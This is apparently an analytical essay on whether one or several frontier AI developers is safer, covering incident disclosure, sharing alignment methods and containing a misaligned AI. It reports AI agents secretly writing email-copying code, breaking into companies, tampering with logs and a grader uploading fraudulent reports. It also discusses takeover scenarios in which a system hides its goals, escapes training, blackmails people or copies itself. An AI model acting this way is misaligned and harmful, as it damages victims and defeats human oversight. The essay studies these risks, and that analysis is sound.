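A disclosure on November 18 could be especially useful to rivals. It reported that a few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI is not sure of the cause, but thinks the behavior may have come from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Other developers also want their models to resist these attacks, and they can now check whether their own training has a similar side effect.

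### Why developers might stay silent

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, describes a voluntary process for disclosing incidents. Any employee can report an incident internally. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

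OpenAI still decides what to publish. It did not disclose an earlier incident in which agents took over an abandoned German wiki, because it did not consider this a security incident. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

Disclosing an incident can also hurt the developer. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents that might be relevant, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, but the company that searches hardest for incidents will probably find the most, and so look less safe than rivals that never search and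 have nothing to disclose.

### How airlines and nuclear operators share failures

Airlines have faced a similar problem. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. NASA runs it, because pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons, and the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. But airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that can demand evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong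 version of METR and Redwood's findings wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators the same access that the NTSB has.

In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but they realized their mistake in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but it did not. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake with a reactor from the same company, and part of the core melted.

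Later that year, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects its members' plants, collects reports of accidents and near misses, and shares the lessons with all the operators. It keeps its plant ratings confidential but shares them with the heads of other operators, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings.

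Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve for years, with little success. In 1987, the government regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Most US electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they had little to lose by telling each other about their mistakes through INPO. An AI version would lack that advantage because AI companies compete for the same customers. Airlines do too, but a report of a confusing landing instruction rarely helps a rival sell tickets, whereas an explanation of why a model misbehaved might reveal how its developer trains models. An AI institute would need investigators who could see those details and pass on only the lesson.

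### What the law requires

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives a developer five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The reports aren't made public, so other developers can learn from them only if a regulator passes on the lessons.

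California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the incidents of 2026 would probably not qualify.

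Reporting deadlines that start when a developer learns of an incident also don't push developers to look for incidents. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to tell Australia. A five-day reporting deadline would have saved about 24 of those 84 days. Requiring developers to search test records every week could have saved more. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome this.

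### A lone developer's own records

A single project could see all its own data, so it would not need a rival to disclose anything and could apply a lesson to every model it was building. It would also have less reason to fear losing customers over bad publicity. In the Irregular case, a single project would have avoided both the delay of about ten days in spreading the warning and Google's longer silence.

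But most of the delay came before anyone noticed the breaches, even though OpenAI had data on its own incidents for months before it looked properly. With several developers, more people have a reason to look. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance each month of deciding to search for a particular shared fault. The average wait is five months with one developer and about a month and a half with five, if the first to find the fault tells the others. A lone developer could get the same benefit by searching all the time, but no rival's announcement would prompt it to search.

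A national project might also classify its accidents to avoid alarming voters or helping foreign rivals. Victims might still notice some accidents, as Hugging Face did, but most of the organizations in these incidents apparently noticed nothing until a developer told them.

### Failures that give no warning

The agents of 2026 were fairly easy to investigate once people looked, because they often wrote down what they were doing. In one of OpenAI's June cases, a model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that downloading hospital data might be unethical, then downloaded it anyway. The harm was also limited. OpenAI believes the agents that attacked Hugging Face were narrowly focused on solving their test, and nobody has reported a death or injury from any of the breaches.

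Developers could not learn in time from a system that hid its goals until it could cause a catastrophe. AI systems have already made crude attempts at concealment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and in October one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. One of METR and Redwood's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

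How much developers can learn from each other therefore depends on how many dangerous faults cause smaller accidents first. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of an alignment failure, and shared lessons prevent half of the failures that would follow a smaller accident. If 80% of failures would follow one, each developer's risk falls to 6%, and the chance that at least one developer fails falls from 41% to 27%. If 20% would, that chance falls only to 38%. Both figures are well above the 10% risk of a lone developer that learned nothing from its own accidents. So someone who thinks a single failure would be catastrophic should not expect shared lessons alone to make five developers safer than one.

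## Sharing or withholding alignment techniques

Developers can learn from each other's successes as well as their accidents. If one finds a training method that reliably produces aligned systems, the others could adopt it before they have a failure of their own. Davidson's case for several developers relies partly on this, but Scher doubts that a company would give such a valuable method to its competitors. Whether the method spreads depends largely on how expensive it is to use and whether it also improves products.

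### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike divides it into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is any ability the model loses. The development tax is the staff time, computing power and money that alignment takes, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay it adds before release.

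Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch. For example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. More people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions, although the products also differed in other ways.

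A lone developer would also pay the alignment tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay reduces sales. But its customers could not switch to a less careful competitor.

According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the alignment tax and finding ways to reduce it. Publishing a method with a low tax reduces the tax for everyone, but publishing one with a high tax may achieve little, because rivals can read about it and decide not to use it.

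### How a safety method became a product method

Sometimes the performance tax is negative, meaning alignment makes a model more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

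Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published an early version of RLHF in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at following instructions. Leike roughly guesses that this work cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. It took about nine months. The first version lost some ability to translate and answer questions, but OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training text back in.

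Customers liked the result, and human reviewers on average clearly preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT in 2022, and other companies now use RLHF or something like it. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have had a good commercial reason to adopt it.

People in AI safety still disagree about whether RLHF research did more good than harm. In a discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF had contributed greatly to ChatGPT's success, and so to the commercial race. The critic recalled that Christiano had expected a smaller effect, because if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. The reply was that somebody else would probably have developed RLHF anyway.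 Others attribute ChatGPT's success more to its simple chat window, since programmers already had access to a similarly trained model that had caused much less excitement.

If even the inventors of a safety method can't easily predict its commercial value, a company may keep every promising method secret until it knows more.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

A developer could publish an alignment method because it fears what a rival's misaligned system might do. It might also want to look responsible, or to attract researchers who care about safety and like to publish. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists other selfish reasons for companies to reveal their research: to show how strong they are, to scare cautious competitors out of the race, or to put an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it.

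But sharing a method like RLHF may improve a rival's products. A full account of the method may also reveal how the developer trains its models, or help a rival fix the problem that was delaying its next release. Davidson thinks sharing would fit many companies' stated missions, but accepts that they might not do it. He points out that a company could instead find a way to prove that its own AI was aligned, which would give it a commercial advantage until competitors could do the same.

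### A leader and one rival

Suppose a leading developer finds a method that would reduce its only rival's chance of an alignment failure from 10% to 6%. A failure by the rival would do $2 trillion of damage in total, and sharing the method would cost the leader $8 billion in lost sales. Sharing therefore reduces the expected damage by 4% of $2 trillion, or $80 billion. But the leader benefits only from the part of the damage that it would have suffered itself. If f is that share, and R is what the leader gains in reputation and recruitment, sharing pays when

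f × $80 billion + R > $8 billion

If R is zero, the leader has to bear more than 10% of the damage for sharing to be profitable. If it bore 1%, perhaps through frightened customers and stricter regulation, it would gain $0.8 billion from sharing and lose $8 billion. If it bore 25%, it would gain $20 billion for the same loss. If publishing also brought $5 billion in reputation and recruitment, bearing about 4% of the damage would be enough.

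In all these cases, the world as a whole would be better off if the leader shared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may invest too little in reducing harms that fall on other people, and the same reasoning applies to sharing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing companies that each count only their own share of the danger but keep the full benefit of getting ahead, so they develop AI faster than they would if they coordinated.

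A large enough disaster could make sharing worthwhile even for a selfish company. If the leader is worth $1 trillion and its rival's failure would destroy the leader too, the 4-point reduction is worth $40 billion to the leader, five times what sharing costs. This is true even though the leader's loss would be a tiny part of the world's. If the leader instead expects the failure to embarrass only the rival and bring the leader more customers, it has no selfish reason to help. So companies that take the danger of catastrophe seriously should be more willing to share.

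### Rivals that use the method to go faster

The example assumes that the rival uses the method to become safer. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, describes how a safety breakthrough could reach every company and leave AI just as risky as before. If a method makes a given system safer, a company can use it to build a more capable system at the old level of risk. People do something similar when they drive faster because they are wearing seatbelts, but competition gives companies another reason to do it.

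If the rival in the example traded most of the safety gain for speed, so that its risk fell only to 9%, sharing would reduce the expected damage by $20 billion. Ignoring reputation, the leader would then benefit from sharing only if it bore more than 40% of the damage. If the rival traded all of the gain for speed, sharing would prevent no damage.

In the group's model, this matters less for companies that already build the most capable system they can. They can't easily turn extra safety into extra capability, so the method makes them safer. A careless company is more likely to be in that position than a fairly careful one. Sharing a small improvement with a careless rival may therefore do more good than sharing it with a fairly careful one, while a large enough improvement should help with both.

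Faster safety progress can also make companies more willing to slow down, because it shortens the pause needed for safety to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that risk a disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. Each can watch the other and pause at any time. Suppose capabilities are ahead by six months of full-speed work. If safety advances half as fast as capabilities do at full speed, the pause has to last 12 months. If it advances three-quarters as fast, eight months is enough.

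In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes it easier for two self-interested companies to keep to a safe pace, although they may still race if the danger is low enough. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as fixed, but real companies could increase it by sharing methods. Whether sharing a method makes companies more cautious or faster therefore depends partly on whether each can see its rivals slow down and can respond.

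### What rivals learn about each other

Publishing a method can also reveal how capable its developer's models are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies when information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. It extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which competitors give up safety to gain performance, but its competitors are two states and luck can affect the outcome.

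The state with the better performance doesn't always win. If it is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where m is how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 62% if m is 5 and 99% if m is 50.

When both states know each other's capabilities, they compete less and take more care if they are far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless the race is very decisive. In one set of simulations, public information became more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, rose above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

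The worst case is a close race in which the state with even the smallest lead is certain to win. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by enmity (how much a state minds its rival winning), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. An honest count might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned how advanced their rival was and sped up their own satellite program.

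The information in this model is about capabilities, which many alignment methods reveal little about. A test that anyone can run on a public model, for example, reveals almost nothing. A paper about an unreleased model could reveal a great deal, but a developer can avoid much of the problem by demonstrating its method on a public model instead. Keeping capabilities secret also has a drawback. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are less likely to keep to a safe pace if they can hide internal progress, because one of them could build up a large lead before the other noticed.

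In another version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own care, as the leader did in the $80 billion example. If neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, each state's safety level can fall by up to 45%.

### What companies share and what they keep

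Companies seem readier to share tests than details of how they train their products. Bowman and colleagues describe how Anthropic has been releasing its test materials, including its blackmail scenarios and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an AI agent can secretly do something harmful while carrying out an ordinary task. In October 2025, Anthropic also released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI puts another through simulated situations and a third scores how the second behaves. Earlier that year, it released software for tracing some of the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer.

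A company loses little by giving such tools away, because a rival can't easily turn them into a better product. Sharing them may also help the company learn of faults that other people find. But developers that all rely on the same tests will tend to miss the same problems, and a model may learn to recognize a well-known test.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could help companies share warnings like the ones that followed the Hugging Face attack, but a company can warn others about a danger without explaining how it trains its models to avoid it.

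Competition law does not necessarily prevent companies from cooperating further on safety. US authorities judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting case by case, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which distinguishes safety standards from agreements about prices or output.

Frontier developers rarely publish the data, scoring rules and exact training sequence behind their products. Bowman and colleagues write that companies publish a significant part of their work on testing alignment only after long delays or not at all, and that this leaves room for blind spots. A rival that reads about a method tested on a small model may not know how to make it work on a frontier model.

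RLHF is an obvious exception to Scher's complaint that most published safety research is far from products. He thought research on how people, or weaker AIs, can supervise stronger ones came closest to being useful. Other exceptions have followed. In December 2024, OpenAI described how it trained its reasoning models to recall and think about its safety rules before answering. Early in 2025, Anthropic described how to train filters that stop users from getting dangerous information out of a model, and it later used such filters in its products. Competitors could copy these practical methods, though the filters mainly prevent misuse and would not correct a model's goals. Scher's complaint therefore overstates how far published ideas are from products, but it is fair about the details that make those ideas work.

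AI systems that do alignment research could make sharing easier or harder. Leike argues that such systems can be expensive to run because they don't have to compete for customers. If their work would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% alignment tax would raise that cost only to 11%. He thinks everyone should share the resulting progress freely. But a system that can do alignment research can probably also help build more capable models, so a company might publish the system's findings but keep the system private.

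### Fewer failures, but more alike

An alignment technique that developers share can prevent many separate failures but also cause the same failure in all their models. RLHF may already have done this in a mild form. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their choices can teach it to flatter. This is probably one reason five of the six models in the 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI were sycophantic.

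Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of an alignment failure and a common-cause share of 0.2. The chance that at least one fails is 36%, and the chance that all five fail is 2%. They then adopt a shared method that halves each developer's risk to 5% but raises the common-cause share to 0.8. The chance that at least one fails drops to 9%, but the chance that all five fail doubles to 4%.

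Someone who thinks a single failure would be catastrophic should welcome this trade, but not someone who is relying on at least one aligned system to protect everyone. The chance that all five developers fail is roughly the common-cause share times each developer's risk, so a method that halves the risk makes this outcome less likely only if the share less than doubles. If the share were already 0.8, it could not double, so halving the risk would reduce both the chance of any failure and the chance that all five fail. Sharing therefore most clearly helps when developers already use similar methods. When their methods are very different, they could reduce the danger of all failing together by sharing several methods and letting each company choose, or by keeping one promising alternative in use.

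### One developer with nothing to share

A lone developer could use a new alignment method in all its models as soon as it worked. Its teams could see the production details that rivals now keep from each other, and no competitor could use the method to overtake it.

If there were only one frontier developer, no other would try its alignment method on a different model. Suppose a method has a hidden flaw, and each group that tries it independently has a 40% chance of finding the flaw. If three rivals try it and report what they find, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 78%. A lone developer could ask three of its own teams to try the method, but they would probably use similar models and tests, so their combined chance would be lower.

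A merged Western project would still have to decide which alignment techniques to share with China. It would have good reason to share them if it thought a Chinese alignment failure could destroy it too. But governments might classify a technique that also made AI more useful to their armed forces, and the researchers who understood it best would then be barred from explaining it to the only other people building comparable systems.

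## Whether aligned AIs could contain a misaligned one

Even if developers share their best alignment methods, one of them may still build a misaligned system and fail to catch it. The containment probability, c, is the chance that aligned AIs and the people using them then stop that system before it causes a catastrophe. The case for having several developers depends more on c than on anything else.

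### Copying whatever works

The most hopeful argument starts from the likelihood that a misaligned system would be outnumbered. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, all 100 parties should end up with equal shares, and people will still control 99% of the future.

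Containing a misaligned AI with aligned ones requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of people can do something equivalent to whatever a misaligned AI with similar resources does to gain long-run influence. If the AI makes a fortune by designing batteries, an aligned AI can design batteries too and pay the profits to its owner. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and doesn't think it is strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to act on.

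| How copying could fail | Example | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, so they have nothing to copy with | The most important failure |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | Not a great worry |
| Institutions | Organizations that chase short-term measures outcompete the rest | A real but smaller problem |
| Human fragility | The AI threatens to release a plague that can't hurt it | A real asymmetry, though people could take extreme precautions |
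| Persuasion as fragility | The AI changes what an aligned AI's owner wants | Possibly worse, since people dislike isolation |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
| Bargaining | A 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | The AI takes risks that careful people refuse | Probably minor |
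| Coordination | AIs with simple goals make deals more easily than people do | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Civilizations like ours may exist inside simulations | Strange, but no clear problem |
| Other preferences | People spend resources on living well, while the AI invests everything | Mostly minor, but he is unsure |

The last row can make a large difference. If the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and people devote a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the total effort is about 9% instead of 1%.

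Readers of the post were more doubtful than Christiano. In a poll attached to it, 23 people gave a median probability of 28% that the assumption is good enough to act on. One commenter asked how people would come to hold 99% of the resources, and suggested this could happen if AI improved gradually and most developers had solved alignment. Another, Wei Dai, pointed out that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans for them, especially if misaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes.

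For containment, though, whether people survive matters more than how resources are divided in the long run. People could own 99% of all resources and still die in a plague, so fragility and threats are more serious here than drifting values or simulations. Christiano also notes that a large majority doesn't need to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because the majority can stop the minority from using it. For example, people who control the power stations can cut off a data center's electricity.

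### Why aligned AIs might still lose

Steve Byrnes argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to protect the world from a misaligned one in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AIs enough to let them act.

An aligned AI's owner may not trust it even when it is right. Suppose an AI warns its owner that a rival company's system is preparing an attack and asks for permission to disable that company's data centers. A misaligned AI might give the same warning to get rid of a competitor. If the owner is 90% sure that the AI is aligned, real attacks are under way 1% of the time, and a misaligned AI gives false warnings 10% of the time, then only about half of the warnings are real. The owner would be sensible to hesitate, but a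 real attack might succeed in the meantime.

The misaligned system would also have fewer scruples. In an introductory series that Max Ra quotes, Byrnes lists stealing, lying, and causing wars, blackouts and pandemics among its advantages. The system also wouldn't need several governments and companies to agree.

Byrnes thinks that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society probably won't be enough. He sees a few extreme alternatives, all of which he considers unlikely: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs defend the world without accepting human correction, or building an enormous defense system after an AGI has already caused a disaster. Seth Herd has a similar worry even if alignment works. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he expects that more and more people will have self-improving AGIs that obey them, unless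 someone prevents it.

Such proposals make sense only if defense is very hard. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that if defending against a weapon is as easy as attacking with it, building defenses makes at least as much sense as striking first.

According to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short, tentative post, a defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. A security expert, for example, has to understand computers as well as a hacker does, because both have to find the same weaknesses. The post's one exception is that a defender can sometimes rule out a whole category of attacks without knowing each one, as when programmers prove mathematically that a program can't misbehave in a certain way.

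If the thesis is roughly right, only a frontier AI can hold off another frontier AI, which supports having more than one frontier developer. But any AI strong enough to defend the world could also endanger it if its own alignment failed.

### Two takeover attempts

How hard it is for defenders to contain a misaligned system depends on what the system does. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) describes two scenarios.

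In one scenario, the system behaves well after its release and becomes part of the economy, and perhaps of the government and army. It gains control of factories and other resources while hiding its goals, and attacks only once it can defeat resistance quickly. In the other scenario, a much less capable system attacks during or shortly after development. It might be good at hacking and reasonably good at planning, and might try to cause chaos by launching cyberattacks, blackmailing people and trying to get someone to make a known pathogen.

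Barten and Martin give several reasons why a misaligned system might act before it was sure of winning, even if waiting seemed more sensible. It could be overconfident, or it might expect its developer to replace it in a few months and prefer a small chance of success to none. Such early attempts would be the easiest to defeat, and would serve as a warning of what might come later.

The patient system is harder to stop because the defenders may not notice the threat. *More thoughts on the human-AGI war* agrees with an earlier essay that a hostile AI would probably make slow, hidden moves that never cause a general alarm. By then, a company may also depend on the system, so switching it off would be expensive even if some people were suspicious.

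### What the law allows

Barten and Martin assume that intent-aligned AIs would have to obey the law because their owners do. These AIs would therefore need permission to act, while a misaligned system can break into computers to copy itself and hire people with stolen money.

They suggest five legal forms that a defensive AI could take. An AI working for a private security company could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. An AI police force would have wider powers, but could use them only in its own country and only after someone had broken the law. An AI army could act abroad, but might start a war. An AI security service could act secretly, with a similar risk if anyone found out. An AI could also advise or even replace a head of government, which would give it the most freedom to act and make its own alignment matter most.

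The developer's consent would remove many of these obstacles. In an ordinary alignment failure, the developer didn't want a misaligned system and may welcome outside help in stopping it. But it may not agree that anything has gone wrong. When Gemini broke into three companies in 2026, Google did not consider it misalignment. A developer that took the same view of a more dangerous incident could refuse outside help until a court or government overruled it.

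Borders cause further delay. OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Australian officials would have needed American cooperation to act on the computers running the agent. Governments could agree in advance on when one country may ask another to shut down a system, and how quickly the other country must respond. New laws could also give defensive AIs more freedom, though Barten and Martin warn that these could create new dangers or make people's lives worse, and might be hard to pass.

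### Is one open door enough?

Security engineers often use several imperfect defenses, hoping each will stop some of what the others miss. But Barten and Martin worry that if an attacker can win in one domain that is enough for takeover, such as hacking or biology, offense "breaks defense in its entirety." They call this the single domain theorem.

The odds of containing a misaligned AI depend heavily on whether there is any single domain in which winning is enough for takeover. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of holding each of three domains, and the results are independent. The defenders hold out 73% of the time if the attacker needs to win only one domain, and 99.9% of the time if it needs to win all three.

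In Barten and Martin's example, which seems to involve several domains, a system escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. Defenders could interrupt this plan at any of the four steps. If they have a 30% chance of stopping it at each, the plan succeeds only 24% of the time. But if nobody notices the failures and the system can try three times, the chance that it succeeds at least once rises to 56%. Several weak defenses that work quite well against one attempt can therefore work badly against an attacker that can keep trying.

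The domains may depend on each other. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a scenario in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He argues that people could build good defenses against such weapons, but only if the attacker has not taken over local security forces, can't hack the defenses, and does not control what everyone reads.

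This makes the single-domain claim more plausible in one way, because losing one domain may make it easier to lose the next. For example, a successful cyberattack could switch off the sensors that detect a new disease. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance in each of two domains and must win both, it succeeds 1% of the time. If winning the first raises its chance in the second to 50%, it succeeds 5% of the time. The attacker still has to win more than once, though, and each success may alert someone, which makes the claim less plausible.

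Partial defenses can also deter an attack. Buterin thinks a powerful AI in a comfortable position would be reluctant to risk that position on an attack that might only partly succeed. Deterrence should work fairly well against the patient system in Barten and Martin's scenarios, but it would do little against a system that expects its developer to delete it next month.

### Does attack usually get easier?

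Scher's urn argument and much of Byrnes's pessimism depend on attack being easier than defense. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks history gives little support to predictions of a dramatic shift in the balance between the two. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Cyberattacks have persisted, but they haven't caused the disaster that someone from that time might have expected on hearing that terrorists would carry such powerful computers in their pockets. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok also finds almost no long-run trend since 1400 in the share of people who die in war.

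His tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. A hacker needs secure computers, and an invading army has to hold the land it takes. If a technology makes attack easier for everyone, the attacker also becomes more exposed.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Deaths in war depend on politics and wealth as well as weapons, and the balance between attack and defense can shift without changing the death rate. Castles helped defenders until cannon made them much less useful. One reader of Tabarrok's post pointed out that modern encryption greatly favored defenders, and without it much less of the economy would be online. People put valuable things where they can protect them, so modest losses don't show that the balance stayed the same.

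A long-run average also offers little reassurance if one bad period can do permanent harm. Stronger neighbors have destroyed many societies, and later improvements in defense did not bring them back. Tabarrok's explanation may not apply to AI either, since a misaligned system that did not need clean air or food could use weapons that threatened people far more than itself.

Speaking of a single offense-defense balance is misleading. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from the blog The Course Correct, defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost, for a particular pair of opponents and a particular goal. In its example, an invader must spend three times as much as a mountainous country to take half its territory, which favors the defender. Taking all of it might require spending only as much as the defender, because the defender has too few people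 to protect everything.

Likewise, people might easily stop a misaligned AI from seizing a country's factories but be unable to stop it from hiding copies of itself on a few thousand computers. Because c concerns catastrophe, a hidden copy is not yet a failure of containment, but the defenders would have to stop it again every time it tried something.

### The defenders' advantages

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known optimistic answer in a 2024 interview with TIME. He said that if someone's AI behaves badly, whether by accident or design, smarter good AIs will take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people. He wanted to spread AI widely so that progress would be as fast as possible and bad actors would always be behind.

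The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if everyone had powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own dangerous weapons although the police have the legal monopoly. His example shows that order can survive when weapons are common, but a misaligned AI could make many copies of itself, which a gun owner can't do. LeCun also assumes that the good AIs are smarter. If two developers were tied for the lead, the misaligned system could easily be at least as capable as any of its opponents.

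A comment under *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* makes a more careful version of this argument: even if many people can train an AGI at home, they may not be able to destroy the world with it, because stronger AIs can protect people from weaker ones. This is persuasive for small actors, but it doesn't help much when the misaligned system belongs to one of the largest developers.

The law gives defenders some advantages as well as restrictions. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI can have open access to money, staff and communications, work with the authorities, and ask for help. A company that finds an intruder can publish the details so that others can look for the same signs, whereas the intruder has to keep its plans secret. A misaligned system that needs thousands of processors must steal them or rent them under a false identity, and either can attract attention.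 These advantages are larger if the public is already worried and the defenders know whom to call. They also depend on misaligned systems not finding ways to cooperate.

### Cyberattacks

Barten and Martin rate cyberspace "moderately offense dominant", though they call all their ratings speculative. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually have a large advantage. An AI that is very good at finding flaws can help an attacker break into existing software, but a developer can use the same AI to find the flaws before releasing the next version. Some flaws would remain, for instance because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a program to do. Buterin expects few such flaws in the small programs that protect the most important systems.

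Part of his evidence is an AI research tool's estimate that errors per line of code are falling, which is weak support for such a strong prediction. His reasoning about new software is better, but hospitals, power companies and governments use a lot of old software, and some will take years to replace it.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that defense is uneven, since Hugging Face stopped its attackers but most of the other victims apparently noticed nothing. A system that meant to stay hidden would probably be even harder to notice than those agents, which were mostly trying to finish narrow tasks.

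### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. Anthropic's restricted sale of Mythos can serve this purpose, and OpenAI's Daybreak program aims to give defenders fuller access to its models.

This helps more the faster defenders can act on what they find. Suppose owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every two months. A three-week head start would then protect about a fifth of the computers, and a seven-month head start would protect about 91%. Such programs should therefore help most where fixes install automatically, and least where a small organization has to schedule and pay for the work.

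Even a very large number of repairs may not make an attack much less likely to succeed. Imagine a company with 20,000 flaws, where an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each. If the company fixes 18,000 of them, the attacker still has an 86% chance of finding at least one. If it fixes all but 200, the chance falls to 18%. (Real flaws vary greatly in importance, so fixing the worst ones first would help sooner.)

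A count of repairs therefore can't show whether Daybreak, or any similar program, has protected anyone. Better evidence would be fewer successful break-ins at organizations that had early access than at similar organizations that didn't, or repeated tests in which the same attacking AI succeeded less often after the program than before. Without such a comparison, several months with few break-ins might only mean that attackers chose other targets or that the participants already had better security.

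Giving more organizations early access to a powerful model also creates more places from which someone could steal access to it. A program that helps people defend against criminals using public models may not help much against the developer's own next model, if that model is misaligned and nobody outside the developer has seen it.

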